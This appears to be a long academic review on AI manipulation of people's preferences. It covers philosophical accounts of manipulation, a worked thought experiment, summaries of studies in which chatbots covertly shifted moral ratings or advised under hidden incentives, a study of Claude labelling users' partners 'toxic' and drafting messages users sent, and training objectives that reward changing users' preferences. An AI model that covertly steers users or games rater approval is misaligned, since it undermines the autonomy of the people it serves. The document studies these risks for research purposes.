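Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning while honest persuasion works through it, but manipulation can work through reasoning too. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bypassing view to Noggle, but he discusses it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mainly to show its problems. If "bypassing" means what people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly any everyday tactic qualifies. The salesman's best trick relies on Mara's reasoning. He gives her the false premise that someone else will accept by noon, and she reasons correctly from it that she must decide by then.

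Noggle's own account, from 1996, instead treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which one person tries to get another to violate what the manipulator himself takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account of manipulation, but goes on to criticise it. The salesman knows that there is no rival, so he is trying to make Mara believe something he considers false. He may also know that she has nothing to feel guilty about. The teacher is trying to give her students beliefs and desires that she thinks are good to have. So the account separates these two cases for what seems the right reason, and it also explains what is wrong with the guilt trip even though Mara can see it happening.

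The account is harder to apply to the assistant because it depends on what the influencer believes, and it isn't obvious that a language model has a view about how much a person ought to worry about her pension. If it does have such views, and it chooses five considerations because they favour moving, even though it rates them as minor, it is tricking Mara using only true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a friend about real recent plane crashes to keep him off a plane. If the assistant just raises the five considerations that came up most often in its training data, it isn't tricking Mara, but her preference still depends on which considerations it raised.

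The assistant has to leave some things out and put something first, but that does not justify choosing what to raise because of where it will lead Mara. Noggle makes a similar argument against defending *nudges* on the ground that some influence is unavoidable. Nudges are changes in how options appear that steer people without removing any of the options. In Noggle's example, Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car and can't help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The assistant in Mara's case does not choose what to raise in order to steer her, so this objection does not apply to it.

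### Whether the person accepts how it happened

Perhaps Mara should be the judge. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that led to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. He also set conditions on her judgement, such as that she not be deceiving herself and that her acceptance not come from something that impaired her ability to reflect.

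Christman's test concerns how a preference was formed, which makes it stricter than asking whether Mara is happy now. Five years later, she might love the new city and be glad that the salesman lied to her. But she could still say that she would have hung up if she had known there was no rival candidate, so the salesman fails the test. The teacher passes as long as her students would be content if they saw how her lessons influenced them.

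Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), shows why a person's present approval of a value cannot be enough to establish that the value is her own. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has other interests, so their dean has brainwashers secretly instill Ann's values in Beth. Beth now endorses working all hours as sincerely as Ann does. Their states of mind match in every relevant respect, yet only Ann's devotion is her own. Mele explains that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she cannot practically shed.

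This bypassing is more drastic than any in Mara's three cases. Noggle calls it *global manipulation*, as distinct from ordinary manipulation. Even the salesman leaves Mara able to think again next week, so Mele's condition rules out extreme cases but helps little with ordinary conversation.

Under Christman's test, Mara's acceptance of a conversation shows that the process was permissible, but two permissible processes can lead to opposite preferences. Suppose she later sees a full record of the conversation and has no complaint about it, and that she would also have had no complaint about the other conversation, which would have led her to stay. Then either preference would have been her own.

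Designers can apply a version of this by asking people beforehand. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that researchers should study people's preferences about how their preferences change. Mara might tell the assistant that she is happy for facts about the job to change her mind, but not appeals to guilt. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of a change that has happened. They caution that a platform that earns money from attention has a conflict of interest with users who want to spend less time there, and that it may be wrong to respect some of the wishes people express. The later question also has the same problem as Beth's case, so the answer is better evidence when it agrees with what the person wanted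 beforehand.

### Incentive, intent and harm

The tests so far examine the person, but one can also examine the system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not offer a definition because each axis raises problems.

A system has an *incentive* to change someone if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what causes what and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the person's preferences, to its reward. The salesman's fee obviously creates such a path. The teacher has one too if the college pays her by results, and so does any assistant whose reward depends on ratings from users it could make easier to please. A system may not act on its incentive, and a system without one could still change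 people by accident. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from incentives, so removing them is worthwhile even if they are a poor way to define manipulation.

*Intent* is meant to distinguish steering from accidental influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about consciousness. There is no agreed way to measure intent. One promising idea is to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. A developer could tell one copy of the assistant that its operator earns a fee when people move, and another that the operator earns the fee when they stay. If the first copy talks about careers and the second about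 friendship, the fee is affecting which considerations the assistant raises. This test needs no access to the model's internals, but it would also flag some harmless behaviour, since a good teacher also changes her explanation when the first one has no effect.

*Harm* may be the least useful axis here, though it seems the most relevant. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a proposal that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If Mara would be glad to have moved after moving and glad to have stayed after staying, whether moving harms her depends on which of those preferences we use to judge. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also make the more general point that deciding which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are harmful is itself a value judgement, and often a political one. Some outcomes are harmful on any view, such as Mara signing a lease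 she cannot afford because of the salesman's invented deadline.

### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values, and should not prevent legitimate ones either. Her workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same claim about societies as well as individuals. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, and training systems to avoid it, but this would not address the second requirement. An assistant that treated Mara's old caution as the preference to protect could fail that requirement, because she has spent two years trying to become someone who leads a team and it would be holding her back.

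For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it happens, not on whether the new value is good. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts, and could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Ammann proposes judging such changes by how far the person directs the process and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case falls in between. Finley had no interest in jazz but becomes obsessed after a recommendation system keeps serving videos about it. Nobody forced Finley or asked for consent, and the system chose the videos partly to serve the company's interest in keeping people watching. Ammann offers this proposal as a starting point, not a complete theory.

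The salesman clearly fails, because he invents a deadline to stop Mara from slowing down. The teacher passes if her students can argue back and drop the course. The assistant resembles the system that recommended jazz to Finley, but has no commercial motive. Mara can end the conversation or ask what else she should consider, but she can redirect it only if she realises it could go in another direction.

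That makes Ammann's test more useful to a designer than most tests, because it suggests something to change. The assistant could list all twenty considerations by title before discussing any of them, let Mara pick, and stop when she wants to rather than when she sounds convinced. This would give her more control over the process, but it still wouldn't be neutral, because the assistant would choose the order of the list and the wording of the titles. Better information would not fully solve the problem either, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, values that change through drift or choice do not necessarily end up better informed.

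### A test with two interviewers

None of these tests measures how much an interviewer affects people's choices. The proposed experiment with two processes of reflection can measure this if it compares two interviewers instead. Suppose we randomly assign 200 people who are undecided about a move like Mara's, 100 to each interviewer. Interviewer A opens with careers and interviewer B with relationships, but both cover the same facts. Afterwards, 70 people in A's group choose to move, compared with 40 in B's.

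Each person belongs to one of four types, according to what she would do after either interview. Some would move whoever interviewed them, and some would stay whoever interviewed them. The others would move only after A or only after B. Write *m* for the share of people who would move after either interview, *a* for those who would move only after A, and *b* for those who would move only after B. Ignoring the luck of the draw for a moment, the results mean that

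$$m + a = 0.70 \qquad\text{and}\qquad m + b = 0.40$$

Subtracting one from the other gives *a* − *b* = 0.30. Since *b* cannot be negative, *a* is at least 0.30, so the choice depends on the interviewer for at least 30% of people. The share could be higher, since both columns below fit the results exactly.

| What the person would do | Fewest people dependent | Most people dependent |
|---|---|---|
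| Move after either interview | 40% | 10% |
| Stay after either interview | 30% | 0% |
| Move only after A | 30% | 60% |
| Move only after B | 0% | 30% |
| **Choice depends on the interviewer** | **30%** | **90%** |

Some of the gap may be due to chance, since A may have happened to get more people who were always going to move. With groups of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 17 to 43 percentage points, so a careful researcher would claim that the choice depends on the interviewer for at least 17% of such people. The argument still works if people are unpredictable. If Mara's choice also depends on her mood that day, a 30-point gap means that at least 30% of people have a different chance of moving after A than after B. It could even be that everyone's chance is 30 points higher after A.

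A gap of zero would not prove that the interviewers influenced nobody. If 50 people in each group choose to move, the interviewers may have made no difference. But the result would be the same if half of all people follow whatever the interviewer opens with and the other half choose the opposite. The interviewer would then have determined every choice, with the two effects cancelling out.

Researchers can uncover some of this by dividing people into groups in advance. Suppose half of them rated their career as most important a week before the interview, and 80% of this half move after talking to interviewer A but only 20% after talking to B. For the other half, the figures are 20% and 80%. The overall rate is still 50% for each interviewer, but the 60-point gap within each half shows that for at least 60% of people, whether they move depends on the interviewer. The researchers have to choose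 the division before they see the results, because with enough divisions, some gap will appear by chance. If they find no gap, a division that nobody thought of might still reveal one.

Using software to look for manipulative tactics in the transcripts doesn't measure how much people's beliefs change, though it would be quicker. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, in some cases with a hidden incentive in the model's instructions, and recorded their beliefs before and after. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how far those beliefs moved. A conversation with no recognisable tactics can still change people's beliefs a lot, as the assistant's five true considerations did, and tactics can fail even when a conversation is full of them.

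The two-interviewer test has the opposite limitation. A large gap shows that the interview matters, but not which interviewer, if either, did anything wrong. A third group with no interview would provide an inaction baseline, but not a neutral one, because whatever those people did with the hour would be another influence. The test is better at identifying wrongdoing when the interviewers differ in only one respect and nobody could defend that difference. If they are copies of the same assistant and only the direction of the fee has changed, the fee caused any real gap. If they differ only in which true consideration comes first, a gap of the same size reflects how undecided people respond to conversation.

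### Which distinctions survive

Learning and shaping remain distinct for preferences that already exist. If Mara rules out weekend work whichever interviewer she talks to, both have learned her preference, but an interviewer who talks her out of that refusal without giving her new facts has shaped it. The distinction also holds for a preference she has not yet discovered, such as the one for a four-day week, which any fair presentation of the contract would reveal.

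One could extend this to every preference by saying that an interviewer learns the preferences of people who would choose the same way after any reasonable interview, and shapes everyone else's. This definition is fairly good, but Mara has only one first interview, so nobody can observe which type she is. And if her choice does depend on the interviewer, knowing that would not tell the assistant how to avoid influencing her. She would choose differently depending on whether it opened with careers or relationships, and if it kept quiet, her sister or the property website would influence her instead. Kanwal and Tran describe elicitation as itself an intervention in how preferences form. An assistant therefore cannot follow an instruction to learn an unformed preference without shaping it.

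The assistant can still follow instructions about how it takes part. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, and the last two can be told apart even when the person had no preference beforehand. In Mara's case, there are three questions of fact: whether she formed her preference on the basis of a lie, whether the considerations she heard were chosen to earn somebody else a fee, and whether she could have paused or asked for the considerations left out. The salesman does badly on all three and the teacher does well. The assistant does well on the first two, and could do better on the third by showing Mara what it is leaving out.

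Someone might object that this standard is too lenient, because an assistant could be truthful, disinterested and easy to interrupt and still change what 30 in every 100 people prefer. A friend who habitually talks about careers first affects only a few people, and other friends have other habits, but an assistant with the same habit pushes everyone who uses it in the same direction. That is a good reason to measure how much an assistant influences people, even when nothing is wrong with how it does so. It is also a good reason for a widely used assistant to vary how it opens conversations, so that the effects of its habits don't accumulate across users. It would also be more honest for the assistant to record that Mara came to favour moving in a conversation that began with her career, rather than just that she prefers to move.

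## How much conversation with an AI changes what people value

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports an experiment on whether an AI system can change people's priorities just by helping them think. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting data. One of their dilemmas is almost the same as Mara's.

### Thinking partners that recommended nothing

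The researchers recruited 200 US adults online and gave each of them three dilemmas from Reddit posts by people who wanted advice. One was like Mara's. In another, an 18-year-old wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from his family, which relies on his rent and his care for a younger sibling. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

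Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. All three models had the same instructions to support the participant's reasoning without advocating any value, recommending an action or settling the question. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words and could not reply to it.

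The questionnaire comes from Schwartz's theory. Participants read short portraits of people and rated from 1 to 6 how much each one was like them. The portraits cover four groups of values: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which includes achievement and power, conservation (CO), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (ST), which is concern for others. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from her scores, so that someone who gives high ratings to everything does not seem to value everything more. They then calculated

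$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,\text{OC} + 3\,\text{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{CO} + 5\,\text{ST}}{10}$$

where the weights are the number of questions about each group. A score of zero means that personal and social values are equally important to the person.

Between the first and second rounds, personal focus rose more in the chat groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These differences equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of the first-round scores (*d*), enough to move someone from the middle of those scores to somewhere between the 64th and 70th percentiles. Most of the change came from self-enhancement. Participants did not report caring much less about others. Their self-transcendence scores fell mainly because the researchers subtracted an average rating that had risen.

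In the third round, everyone advised on a new dilemma without AI. The chat groups then differed from the control group by between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect had largely gone after a task that typically took about six minutes. About a third of the narrowing came from a rise in the control group rather than a fall in the chat groups. With 50 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller remaining effect.

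If an assistant asked Mara to weigh her career against her relationship right after such a chat, it might therefore record a higher weight for her career than she would give the next morning. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, or again after a delay.

### What the control group rules out

The control group also advised on the same dilemmas, answered the same questionnaires and read a text they knew came from an AI system, so the difference between the groups must come from the live conversation or something that went with it. The chat groups spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second round and had to put their own thoughts into words. The models could also raise new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those in the original post. To separate these explanations, researchers could have another group spend the extra minutes writing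 notes alone. A further group could discuss the dilemma with another person, to test whether the effect is specific to AI.

Older research on writing assistants gives some reason to think the interaction itself has an effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a model that favoured one side of a debate. According to Rahman and colleagues, both the text and the attitudes people reported afterwards leaned towards the model's side. A 2026 follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, found that most people did not notice the influence and that warnings did not reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions presented as fixed text. However, those assistants favoured one side, which the models in the new experiment were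 instructed not to do.

It is unclear why all three models moved people towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share a Western outlook, since earlier studies have found one in text from such models. But thinking about these dilemmas for longer might have the same effect without any model. The similar results across the three models don't rule out bias, because comparing the models can't reveal a bias they all share.

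Participants reused words and ideas from their own chats. Their advice had more in common with what the model had written to them than with what the same model had written to someone else about the same dilemma. But participants did not become noticeably more alike in which values they put first, and their advice did not converge.

We can't tell from this sample what would happen outside the United States, or when people face the dilemma themselves. Mara's values might change less than those of someone advising a stranger, because she has years of commitments to draw on, but they might also change more, because she would talk for longer and come back the next day.

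The questionnaire measures what people say is important to them in general, not what they decide. Rahman and colleagues did not score whether participants advised the writer to take the job, so the experiment cannot show whether people with a higher personal focus were more likely to give that advice. It also cannot show how many recommendations, if any, the shift of 0.4 points changed.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

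Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied chats meant to shift people's moral judgments. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating considerations, such as pressure on the person who did it. If the rating was below 5, it raised aggravating ones, such as harm the person could have foreseen. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

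When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who completed the follow-up. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this comparison includes only 26 people. Ratings after the neutral chats hardly changed.

The immediate effect is fairly convincing, because acts with similar starting ratings did not move the same way after neutral chats. It is harder to tell how much of the effect lasted, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Two weeks later, ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen for acts that participants had never discussed. Teng and colleagues argue that their results hold up despite this drift. But their main measure counts movement towards the middle as persuasion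 in the persuasive rounds, while upward and downward drift can cancel out in the neutral rounds. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the effect remained after two weeks.

The claim that the effect grew stronger is also doubtful. The paper reports effect sizes for persuasive versus neutral chats of 0.18 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks, but its own test statistics imply that the effect fell from about 0.49 to 0.31. Its much larger effect sizes, some above 2, come from comparing people's ratings in one condition with their own earlier ratings, without accounting for the neutral chats.

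Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people were unaware of the influence, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it. A better test would have been to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

### Why one effect faded and the other lasted

The experiments used different follow-up questions. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so participants could have remembered the arguments or even their last rating. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma, when the previous conversation was less relevant, and never asked participants to reconsider the dilemma they had discussed with the model.

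A conversation could therefore change someone's priorities briefly but her decision for much longer. Mara might think more about achievement while she talks to the assistant, and decide then to take the job. By the next morning she might rank her values as she did before, but still intend to take the job because she remembers deciding to. If so, a questionnaire about her values would show no lasting effect, even though the conversation had changed her decision. Neither experiment tested this. Researchers could do so by asking the same people about their values and the original dilemma, straight after the chat and again two weeks later.

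The neutral chats are not comparable either. In the Hong Kong experiment they were about cats and dogs, so they show that talking to a chatbot does not by itself change a moral rating, but not whether an even-handed discussion of the act would. The three models in the American experiment offered something closer to that kind of discussion, and priorities did change there.

Changes in reported values can last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, for example by having them think about their reasons for holding a particular one. The effects were small to medium. In one study, the effects of a 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later. The three models produced an immediate change of roughly the same size as in those experiments, although changing values was not the goal.

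### Opinions and single choices

Other recent experiments measure opinions about a particular issue, which can change while a person's values stay the same. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as tax, climate and rules for chatbots, and the rest chatted about travel. The researchers encouraged people to treat the model as a discussion partner, and conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on general political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI.

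To judge whether this influence was desirable, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with the results of deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers record the opinions of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Across the 65 proposals, the models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. People who chatted about travel showed no such pattern, which is good evidence that discussing the proposals with the models caused it.

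The match is only partial, because deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on these questions and the conversations with models did not. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that similar changes in opinion can have different causes. A model might reach the same average as a citizens' discussion by giving people better information, or by being agreeable and fluent.

Shen and colleagues, whose GPT-4o assistant sometimes had a hidden incentive, found that people's beliefs moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Like the figures of 0.94 and 1.30, this is an average of absolute changes, which counts movement in either direction and includes the ordinary instability of people's answers. If someone's answers vary around a fixed view with a standard deviation of σ, and follow a bell curve, two of them will differ on average by

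$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

If a person's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 14 points, two of her answers would differ by about 16 points on average even if nobody had influenced her. To measure how much a chatbot contributed to changes in people's answers, researchers therefore need to compare those changes with the changes among people who had an unrelated conversation.

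*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied one policy choice, whether the United States should spend more or less on defence. Three chatbots running on GPT-4 Turbo gave participants the same facts, but one framed them in favour of lower spending, one in favour of higher spending, and one neutrally. Participants who used a chatbot that favoured one side moved towards that side, compared with those who used the neutral chatbot.

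Some participants moved the other way. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Wise and colleagues describe this as a possible backfire effect, in which an argument based on the wrong values strengthens a person's original view. They call the study exploratory. Of the 514 people they recruited, 178 dropped out, did not talk for long enough or had technical problems. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

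### Comparing the effects

| Study | What people reported | What the AI did | Change | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Supported reasoning without recommending anything | 0.31–0.43 points more than control | Near zero after one more task |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements of particular acts | Tried to change the rating | Down 0.5 or up 1.25 on a 9-point scale | Still present after two weeks, size uncertain |
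| Hewitt and colleagues | Opinions on policies | Discussed the policies | 0.94–1.30 points out of 10, in either direction | Straight after |
| Shen and colleagues | Beliefs related to everyday advice | Gave advice, sometimes with a hidden incentive | About 16 points out of 100, in either direction | Straight after |
| Wise and colleagues | One choice about defence spending | Framed the same facts differently | Towards the framing, compared with a neutral chatbot | Straight after |

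These changes cannot be ranked by size, because they were measured on different scales and only some of the figures are adjusted for changes in a control group. For example, the figures of 1.30 for opinions and 0.43 for values don't show that opinions are three times as easy to change.

Only Rahman and colleagues measured values. Participants in the Hong Kong study judged eight particular acts, although the paper's title refers to moral values. After hearing about the pressure a manager was under, someone can come to see his favouritism as less serious while valuing fairness as much as before. The effect on how participants chose to punish these acts was also weak and inconsistent, which suggests that the change did not spread far even among closely related judgements.

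The five experiments show that short conversations can influence what people report, including when the model recommends nothing. None of them followed a person through a real decision of their own, so they don't measure how often such a conversation changes whether someone moves house or leaves a partner.

### A million and a half real conversations

Observational research can include people making real decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software designed to protect users' privacy. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs about reality, make *inauthentic value judgements*, or act against her values. They call a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that any of these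 is true of her.

They define a value judgement as inauthentic if it does not reflect the person's own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and believes the forest is important, but a conversation pressures her, without her realising it, to adopt the view that economic needs should come first.

The researchers could not directly observe changes in people's values, so they rated each conversation for its *potential* to distort value judgements, which they define as a user delegating moral judgements to the assistant. If Mara asked whether her partner was selfish for wanting to stay, and the assistant simply said he was, the conversation would fit this description whether or not her values agreed with the judgement.

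Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample, so severe potential to distort value judgements was rarer still. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which would include Mara's. Sharma and colleagues point out that even a low rate affects many people because these systems are so widely used.

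In some of the worrying conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to her. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. A few users later told Claude they had regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me". These reports are the clearest signs of actual harm, but they exist only when a user regrets what she did and tells the assistant.

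In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. People may like an assistant that agrees with them or gives a firm answer, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that some may sincerely want to defer to it. Users also often give a thumbs-up before they act, for example by sending a message or ending a relationship, so the rating can't reflect the consequences. People who give feedback may also differ from those who don't.

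The experiments give another reason not to rely on ratings. Participants' opinions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not significantly predict how much their priorities changed, and the Hong Kong participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one. If Mara says the conversation was helpful, the assistant learns that she enjoyed it or found it useful, but not whether it changed what she wants.

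In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. Claude's behaviour, the kind of people who give feedback, or how much they trust AI may have changed.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript begins when the person starts typing, so it rarely shows what she valued beforehand. Mara might ask the assistant for a verdict on her partner because she has no view, or because she has held one for months and wants to hear someone else say it. She could use the same words in both cases. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that delegating a judgement can also be authentic, since someone may have good reasons to defer to a person or system she trusts.

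A transcript also doesn't show what she would have concluded without the assistant. She might have heard from her sister, too, that her partner was selfish. The researchers analysed single conversations, so they usually could not see whether users later changed their minds or acted on what they had heard.

Their measure would also miss the influence that Rahman and colleagues found. The models in that experiment left every recommendation to the participant, so there was little delegation to flag, but people's priorities still changed. The low rate of severe cases is reassuring about users handing their judgement over to Claude, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary, helpful conversation changes which considerations seem important.

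The definition is hardest to apply to someone like Mara. A judgement can be inauthentic only if she has values that it fails to reflect, and a judgement in favour of either city would reflect something she cares about. If she came to believe that her career should take priority, even a researcher with a complete record of her earlier values might be unable to say that the judgement was not her own.

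## Training objectives that do and do not reward changing the person

An assistant's designers can ask beforehand whether they are rewarding it for changing Mara's values, even though it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether it changed them improperly. A training objective is the quantity a system is trained to maximise. If a system scores higher when people come to want something different, training will favour behaviour that changes what they want, whether or not the designers intended it.

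### When the person who gives the score can change

Designers usually model a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on that action, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues, who defined influence by comparison with the inaction baseline, drop the fixed reward function. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the person has an evaluating state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and $R_\theta$ scores each step as she would judge it from that state. The evaluating state is part of what the system's action *a* can change, along with the rest of the world, *s*:

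$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In the paperclip game, θ was fixed and the robot had to learn it. Here θ can change, and the model assumes that the system already knows every $R_\theta$ and how each action affects θ. The difficulties below would therefore remain even if a system knew people's preferences perfectly.

In the earlier example, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before they change him and +100 afterwards. If the system shows him the theories at every step and adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. From the third step on, the total is higher than if the system had left him alone.

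The original Bob thinks the system should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, and the converted Bob thinks it always should. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when, as here, there is no single policy that the person would rate best in every state they could reach, so someone has to decide which state's ratings to use.

Answering with a score lower than −100 would not settle the conflict between Bob and his converted self. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give a score low enough to outweigh all the scores his converted self would give. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on adjusting them forever.

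A more complex formula wouldn't help either if it used only the scores. In the version of Bob's story with the swimming lessons, the same scores describe a change that seems welcome, so the formula would give both changes the same result.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose scores count. In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is the score for step *t* as judged from state θ, and *H* is the number of steps, called the horizon. The person is in state $\theta_t$ at step *t*, starting in $\theta_0$ and ending in $\theta_H$. The policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing.

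| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Each moment belongs to the self who lives through it | Pays for turning people into selves who give higher scores |
| Final | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every objection the person had before she changed |
| Initial | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Later changes earn nothing | Locks in early preferences, and can still change the person |
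| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_\theta(t)$ | Lets people develop as they would have anyway | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still change the person |
| Constrained | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | Rules out influence altogether | Often permits only inaction |
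| Myopic | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the current step alone | A system that ignores the future has no reason to prepare the person for it | Some influence pays immediately |
| Privileged | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen state $\theta^*$ | Uses the correct standpoint, if there is one | Somebody has to choose the standpoint |
| Unambiguously desirable | A policy that every θ rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without costing another | Harms no self, by that self's own lights | Often permits only inaction |

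The real-time objective can reward influencing a person even when both her original and influenced selves prefer inaction. Suppose she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and 25 and 20 once influenced. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self gives both options higher scores. Adding the scores makes sense only if a point from one self is worth the same as a point from the other, and nothing in her judgements supports that.

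The initial objective can still go wrong, although it looks safer because a system gains nothing by making $\theta_0$ easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. The initial objective rewards the assistant for motivating him and keeping him at it, even though Derek, once he is a poet, hates the life and rates it −10 at every step. The natural-shift objective rewards the same behavior, because without the assistant he would have gone on dreaming of poetry.

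Under the final objective, the best policy for the assistant is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop, so that the ambitious Derek, not the miserable one, judges the whole period.

### What existing training resembles

Most developers have not deliberately chosen among these objectives. They train as if preferences were fixed, so the way they collect feedback determines which version of the user's preferences counts. Recommender systems trained on clicks over a long session come close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

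Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the final objective. An annotator judges a response after reading all of it, when it may already have influenced her. If flattery, a confident tone or a missing caveat makes her judge the response more favourably, training rewards it. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation works the same way, except that the whole conversation can influence the rating.

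The match is loose because it treats each word as a step that might sway the reader. If a step is instead a whole reply, the same training looks myopic, because it usually scores one reply at a time. The training also gives the system a reason to influence the annotator, who may never be the user. When feedback comes from many people in many moods that the system cannot tell apart, the learned reward is a blend that does not represent any one of them. Carroll and colleagues class this blend as a privileged objective whose standpoint nobody chose.

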